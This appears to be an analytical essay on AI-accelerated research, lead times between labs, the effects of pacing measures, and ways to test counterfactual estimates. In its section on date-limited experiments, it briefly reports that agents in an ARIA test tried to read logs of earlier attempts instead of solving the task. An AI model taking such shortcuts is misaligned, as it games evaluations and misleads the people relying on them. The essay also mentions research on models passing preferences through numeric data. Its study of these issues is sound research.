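The speed-up can also change during the period. If it climbs steadily from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months, its average is 1.45 and the lab gains 2.7 months. A lab with a speed-up of 1.7 from the start would gain 4.2 months.

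Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, has described a larger effect. In September 2026, he wrote that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before general release, and that productivity had risen so much that "we shifted some of our plans 6 months ahead" (quoted in Liberty, *Living One Model Ahead*, 2026). If the formula applied, gaining six months would require working three times as fast for three months, or twice as fast for six.

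But Sottiaux was talking about some of the company's plans, presumably the ones that had moved furthest. They were plans for products, which depend heavily on writing software, the work that AI currently speeds up most. A product can ship six months early while the next model arrives only a few weeks early, because the model also needs experiments and a long training run. Liberty makes a similar point about OpenAI's report that its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The agents add a lot of work, but they don't make research 3.1 times as fast.

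### Compounding and leakage

When a lab releases a model, it gives up exclusive use of it, but by then it may already have a better one. Days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a mathematical result from a model it called significantly more capable than Astra. Liberty therefore asks whether a lab's private lead grows faster than it spreads to others.

A small model makes the question more precise. Suppose the lab gains s − 1 months of lead every month, while rivals remove a share d of the existing lead by reading papers, hiring staff and training on the lab's outputs. The lead stops growing when the gain equals the loss:

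stable lead = (s − 1) / d

With a speed-up of 1.7 and rivals who close 10% of the gap each month, the lead settles at seven months, or three and a half if they close 20%. A permanent advantage in research speed can therefore produce a lead that lasts but stops growing.

A longer lead may also make the lab's private model more useful relative to its rivals' models. If each month of lead adds c to the speed-up, the stable lead is (s − 1) / (d − c), where s is the speed-up without this addition. If c is 0.05 and d is 0.1, the lead doubles from seven months to 14. If c is at least as large as d, the lead grows without limit.

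Nobody has measured c or d, and both probably vary. Secrecy lowers d, while a paper, a public release or a departing researcher can raise it sharply. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes compounding plausible. But Google matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in less than eight weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a lead that was already compounding. Cotra's point that ideas get harder to find also makes compounding less likely, because the speed-up from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new rate.

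Forecasts for AI research itself depend partly on compounding. Lifland and colleagues now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. One of their simple calculations, which assumes no further acceleration from automation, gives July or September 2027. Their full model includes that acceleration and gives February 2027 when set to match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Part of the difference comes from a higher estimate of how good AI already is at research, so compounding accounts for less than the five to seven months between the dates.

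When a lead shrinks because others have learned from it, the field gains. Suppose a lab gains 2.1 months from three months of exclusive use and then sells the model to everyone. If its rivals get the same 1.7-times speed-up, the lab's lead stops growing, but everyone now gains 0.7 months on the old trend each month. Even competitors buy this kind of help: Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field."

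A lab that keeps its model secret retains more of its lead and speeds up its rivals less. It may still move the frontier, because the company with the best model is then improving faster. Publishing the breakthrough would instead give many labs a smaller advantage. Secrecy brings later milestones forward more than publishing does only if that lab alone can outpace many labs sharing its methods.

### What a deliberate delay changes

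The same reasoning can be tested in reverse by estimating how much a deliberate delay sets the field back. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week postponement of pretraining that Amodei announced in November 2026 delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks.

The delay is so short mainly because Anthropic's staff still have their current models and can test new methods on a smaller scale while the large run is on hold. When the run begins in January, it can use whatever they found. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this stock of unused methods an "algorithmic overhang", the counterpart of a compute overhang. It lets the lab recover much of the lost time.

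The exclusive-use formula gives a rough idea of what remains. Suppose the postponed model would have raised the speed of progress from 1.7 to 1.8. Going without it for 42 days loses 0.1 × 42 = 4.2 days of progress at a speed of 1, which takes 2.3 days to make up at a speed of 1.8. The AI Futures Project reached its figure differently, but this calculation shows how postponing a model by six weeks can set progress back by only a few days.

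The loss would be larger with a much better model. If the model raised the speed from 1.7 to 2.7, the same pause would mean losing 42 days of old-rate progress, which would take almost 16 days to make up. The time lost could approach the full six weeks if the dangerous capability depended on that particular training run and smaller-scale research could not bring it closer.

Anthropic has also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that such a wait, applied throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The second delay is longer because the wait applies to every new generation of models, and each generation arrives later because its predecessor began contributing to research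 later. With a wait of 60–90 days, the first delay would be about two months and the second about three and a half to five months.

Limiting research itself has the largest effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly building ever better AI) by a year. Without the cap, the company in their example would use 64% of its compute for this work. A cap leaves researchers with fewer of the experiments that new methods depend on, so they can't build up the same stock of ideas while they wait.

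These estimates all come from people who use related models, and the true delays could be quite different. But it makes sense that postponing one training run would delay progress only a little, postponing the use of every new model would delay it more, and restricting the research that produces those models would delay it most. Breakthroughs should follow the same order. One that only lets a lab start a training run six weeks early may bring later milestones forward by days, whereas one that permanently speeds up research could bring them forward by months.

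How much a pause at one company delays the field depends on its rivals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese labs would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Google depends much less on copying Anthropic, so if it kept working at full speed while Anthropic paused, the frontier might not be delayed by even the two or three days.

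## How lead-time estimates can be tested, and why the tests are weak

A claim that a six-week pause delays the frontier by three days, or that the Transformer saved the field a year, relies on a model of a history that did not happen. Nobody can observe that history, so someone who overestimates a lead usually never finds out. Analysts can still test some of the assumptions behind an estimate, and a few tests can rule out particular claims.

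### What stands in the way

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the breakthrough, so an estimate depends on assumptions that later events cannot correct. The estimated wait for the Transformer, for example, was one year or almost three, depending on when the search for it is assumed to have begun.

A discovery also changes what everyone else does. Rivals copy it, which makes it look less important than it was. Researchers also neglect alternatives, which makes it look more important, and this error won't necessarily cancel out the first.

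People who estimate lead times often don't specify what is missing from the imagined history, a problem Christiano complained about in claims about the Transformer. Two people can therefore give very different delays without disagreeing.

Famous cases are a biased sample because people ask about the advances that look large. Suppose that 100 advances each put the field exactly six months ahead, and each estimate has a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of six months. The largest of the 100 estimates would be about 21 months on average, and that advance would be the one everybody remembered. The true lead in a famous case is therefore probably smaller than the estimate.

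Choosing the metric after seeing the scores has a similar effect. Suppose researchers test a new model on 20 benchmarks, and an ordinary model has a 5% chance of scoring a year ahead of trend on each one by luck. If the benchmarks are independent, an ordinary model has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of doing so on at least one. Real benchmarks overlap, which lowers the chance, but researchers who choose the benchmark this way can still often find an impressive lead.

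Labs keep the best evidence secret. A training log could show when a rival first had a working version of a method, but outsiders usually see only the release date. Someone estimating lead times from public sources can therefore mistake a delay in releasing a model for a delay in discovering how to build it. Even METR, which saw some of Anthropic's internal data, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

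Finally, the people making the estimates often gain from a particular answer. A company benefits from a long estimate when it is selling shares, and from a short one when critics accuse it of speeding up a dangerous race. Researchers who have published a risky method would like to believe that somebody else was about to find it. These motives don't make an estimate wrong, but they are a reason to ask whether the person making it would have accepted the same method if it had given an unwelcome answer.

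### What four partial tests can rule out

Researchers can rerun an old method with modern compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did with LSTMs. If the old method keeps improving, it had not reached its limit, but if it stops improving, the reason may only be years of neglect. Neither result shows when someone would have found the new method.

Forecasters can also register, on the day of a new result, how long they expect rivals to need to match it. scaling01's forecast for Moonshot was close to this, since it named a date and a 90% interval. A registered forecast can refute the belief that a lab's methods are especially hard to reproduce, but only over many cases. Suppose one forecaster always gives an 80% chance that a rival will match a new record within six months, and another always gives 50%. If rivals manage it in eight cases out of ten, the results favour the first forecaster by

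(0.8 / 0.5)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.5)² = 6.9 to 1

That is fairly weak evidence to get from what might be several years of forecasting. It also concerns the catch-up lag, which is only indirect evidence of the counterfactual delay.

Secret rediscoveries come closer to measuring that delay, and they can refute sweeping claims. For example, nobody published differential cryptanalysis until 16 years after its secret discovery, which refutes the idea that somebody always finds an important method within a few years. AI labs could make such comparisons easier by publishing a *hash* of each important internal document. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone alters the file. If a rival later published the same method, the lab could release the document and prove that it existed when the hash was published. Labs would still choose which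 documents to release, so the sample would be biased too.

Several experts can write down estimates of the same delay before seeing each other's answers. If the answers range from three months to four years, an estimate of 11 to 13 months is probably overconfident. Agreement is weaker evidence, since experts read the same papers and can share a mistake.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to register a forecast that would bear on their argument about sudden jumps, but struggled to find one. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely if Christiano was right than if he was, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but finding out whether they happen could take decades.

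Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They bet credibility rather than money. After OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-medal results in July 2025, Christiano confirmed that the event had happened.

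Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%. An AI did win, so someone who had trusted the two men equally could now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. If 16% were the correct probability every time, it would typically take nearly ninety independent bets like this one to favour the forecaster who said 16% by 20 to 1.

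Part of the disagreement had little to do with AI. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explains that his first guess was much lower. He raised it within a week after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal, although AI had not improved. He also points out that Yudkowsky had picked the topic on which they disagreed most, which made it more likely that Christiano had simply misjudged this one.

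Even a yes-or-no question required a long list of rules. Christiano wanted complete solutions within four and a half hours for each day's problems. A company could not adjust its system after seeing the questions, or report the best of a hundred attempts. It was still unclear whether an attempt made after the contest but before the end of 2025 would count, and Christiano would have given that version a 10% chance.

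The bet is poor evidence about jumps in general, as Christiano had said in advance. Olympiad results had no established trend to compare against, and few people had worked on theorem-proving, so the outcome could not show whether progress is smooth in fields where many people work. Still, he expected a gold medal for AI to raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. But AI could have won gold through either a jump or steady progress.

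The choice of problems also mattered. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that even a gold medal might reveal nothing if the problems needed little creativity. Epoch AI's follow-up, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), reported that the five problems the systems solved, just enough for gold, had difficulty ratings of 25 or less, while the sixth was rated 50. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024 and one rated 30 by May 2025, so the gold medals were a sign of greater reliability more than of new ability. With a different set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won.

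Other forecasts for the bet varied widely. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gave 30%, and another reported betting the market's price down from 58% to 40%. These people had probably seen the original odds, so their estimates weren't independent. Still, the range from 8% to 58% was a good reason to distrust anyone who felt sure of the answer.

A better test of jumps would cover many cases, so that one easy set of problems would not decide the result. For example, forecasters could predict how many of the next 20 record-setting models will be more than six months ahead of trend on a named index. Someone who expects frequent jumps should give a higher number than someone who expects smooth progress.

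### AI researchers who know only the past

A newer kind of test would give AI systems only the knowledge available at a past date, then see whether and how fast they made the discoveries that followed. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposing a version of this test. He would train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

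Hassabis proposed this as a test of whether a machine has general intelligence, but it could also help show whether the discovery was within reach in 1911. If a system with no later knowledge succeeded, that would refute the claim that physicists had to wait for new evidence. Its success would not show that anyone except Einstein was likely to make the discovery soon.

Failure would be even less informative, because the model might lack the ability to make the discovery at all. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models can derive consequences from given assumptions but have no mechanism for inventing the assumptions, which was the hard part of general relativity. If that is right, a language model would fail this test even if another physicist had been a month behind Einstein.

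The models researchers have built for this purpose are still too weak. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. It suggests testing whether such models can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. So far, the researchers have shown their models examples of Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new programs. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one, the model changed a plus sign to a minus, turning a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

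Bad transcription is one likely cause. Text from 1930 exists only on paper, and conventional software makes many errors when it transcribes scans of it. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on such transcripts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works.

### How later knowledge leaks in

Talkie should have no information about events after 1930, but it has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some about the United Nations. Such information can enter the training data through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

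Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured these leaks by asking historical models about events before and after their cutoffs. Their own model, with a 1913 cutoff, showed knowledge of up to 0.6% of more than a thousand later events, and talkie showed knowledge of up to 0.9%. They traced one leak, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a long-running series. The library catalogue gave the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

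These low rates are weaker evidence against leaks than they seem, because the models recall few events from any period. The 1913 model could correctly describe and date only about 6% of the events before its cutoff, so its training data may have included many later events that it could not recall. A more capable model would make better use of the same leaked text. The average rate could also hide a serious leak, since a single page on curved spacetime might reveal most of general relativity.

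Modern models are far more capable, but they have been trained on text written after the chosen date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains how such text, which reflects what happened next, can help a model even if its training data never included the test question. For instance, articles from 2019 about the weaknesses of LSTMs could steer a model towards the Transformer without mentioning it.

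Blocking access to later papers doesn't remove what a model learned about them in training. *IdeaScientist* (2026) let models look up only papers from before 2026. As a check, the researchers gave five models the titles of ten later papers and found no reliable recall of their contents. They caution that this doesn't prove the models were unaware of every later paper. Ten papers is also a small sample, since a model that knew a quarter of the later papers would have a 6% chance of knowing none of the ten.

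Another approach, used by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues in *AInstein*, is to turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms, so that a model can't simply recite the answer. But the people who write the puzzles know the solution, and the facts they choose to include can be a strong hint.

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by building simulated worlds with hidden rules, but they still have to be careful about what the agents can read. When the British research agency ARIA (2026) left old logs visible in one such test, agents sometimes tried to inspect earlier attempts instead of working out the rules on their own.

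### Rediscovering recent AI papers

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, came closer to testing AI breakthroughs. They chose three recent AI papers and gave teams of six AI agents the research question and experimental setup from each, but withheld the findings and blocked web access. Du and Chung had divided each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 parts before the runs. The agents recovered 62.7% of the parts on average, from 42% for one paper to 76% for another. Other agent systems averaged between 14% and 21%.

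The agents may have already known some of the answers, because the highest-scoring paper was from 2025 and the models behind the agents came out in 2026. Chung also co-wrote that paper, which makes it harder to phrase the question without hindsight. But the other systems, which used some of the same models, recovered at most 19% of the paper's findings, so simple recall probably doesn't explain the result.

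The agents also worked on two questions for which Du and Chung had no target paper. One was how a language model can pass a preference, such as liking cats, to another model that is trained on lists of numbers. The agents found that the preference transferred best when the adapter, the small set of extra parameters adjusted in training, was medium-sized. Human researchers reported the same pattern in a paper released after the agents' knowledge cutoff.

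This is close to an independent duplicate, and leakage is a much less likely explanation. But Du and Chung had suggested some general directions, including how sensitive the effect was to the training settings, and they later picked out the promising findings by hand. We can't tell from one match how often agents would anticipate the field's next findings.

These experiments also leave out much of the work of choosing a question. An author of one of the original papers rated 24 proposals the agents had made for research beyond its findings, and gave three quarters of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, likewise found that agents managed the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of research. A crucial step in 2017 was suspecting that a translation system could work without recurrence, and an experimenter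 who asks agents to build one from attention alone has already given them that idea.

A date-limited experiment could still help with Christiano's question about what to remove from history. Luo and colleagues mention families of small models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. Suppose much stronger versions could invent the Transformer with a 2016 cutoff but not with a 2013 one. Researchers could then remove individual papers, such as Bahdanau's on attention, from the 2016 training data to see which ones the models needed. The models would probably be Transformers, so the experimenters would also have to hide the models' own code from them.

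### Machine time and calendar time

Even a perfect rediscovery would only show how long a machine needed, and a lead time is a number of calendar years. Many repeated runs could at least show which discoveries are harder for the machine. If a share p of the runs makes a discovery within T days, and the chance of success stays constant, then

discovery rate per run = −ln(1 − p) / T

Suppose half of the runs find idea A within ten days, but only 5% find idea B in that time. A's discovery rate is then 13.5 times B's. If the field took one year to find A, one might infer that B would have taken it 13 or 14 years.

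This inference works only if people and machines find the same things difficult, which is doubtful. An agent may write code in minutes that would take a person a week, yet be worse than the person at noticing which result matters. Calendar time also includes waiting for chips and persuading someone to pay for the experiment. A hundred runs of one model are a poor substitute for a hundred labs because the runs share blind spots.

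Researchers could try to convert machine time into years using discoveries that different groups made independently, with a known length of time between them. We have only a few good examples, mostly from cryptography, and a conversion rate based on those might not apply to AI. For now, a date-limited experiment could be better for showing that an idea was within reach than for estimating how many years the field would have needed.

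### A checklist for a testable estimate

Anyone making a claim about lead time should answer five questions, preferably before looking at the evidence:

1. What is removed from history: a paper, an idea or a whole lab?
2. Which milestone arrives later, and who has to reach it?
3. Which metric decides when someone has reached it?
4. What is the range of possible delays, and how likely is each part of it?
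5. What evidence would count against the estimate?

Take the claim that AI would be two years behind without o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A testable version might be:

> Suppose OpenAI had not trained or announced o1, but other labs still had the staff, chips and published research they had on 12 September 2024. The milestone is the first public model from any developer to match o1-preview's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. There is a 25% chance that the milestone would have been reached less than three months later than it was, a 50% chance that it would have been less than eight months later, and a 10% chance that it would have been more than two years later.

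The probabilities are rough guesses based on how quickly Google and DeepSeek followed and how much they had already published. The original claim of two years could still be right, and it now has a specific probability that others can dispute.

Dated internal records could change these numbers. If Google was already training a similar model in the summer of 2024, the delay would probably have been only a few months. If Google and DeepSeek had each rejected large-scale reinforcement learning and returned to it only after OpenAI's announcement, a middle estimate of eight months would be too low.
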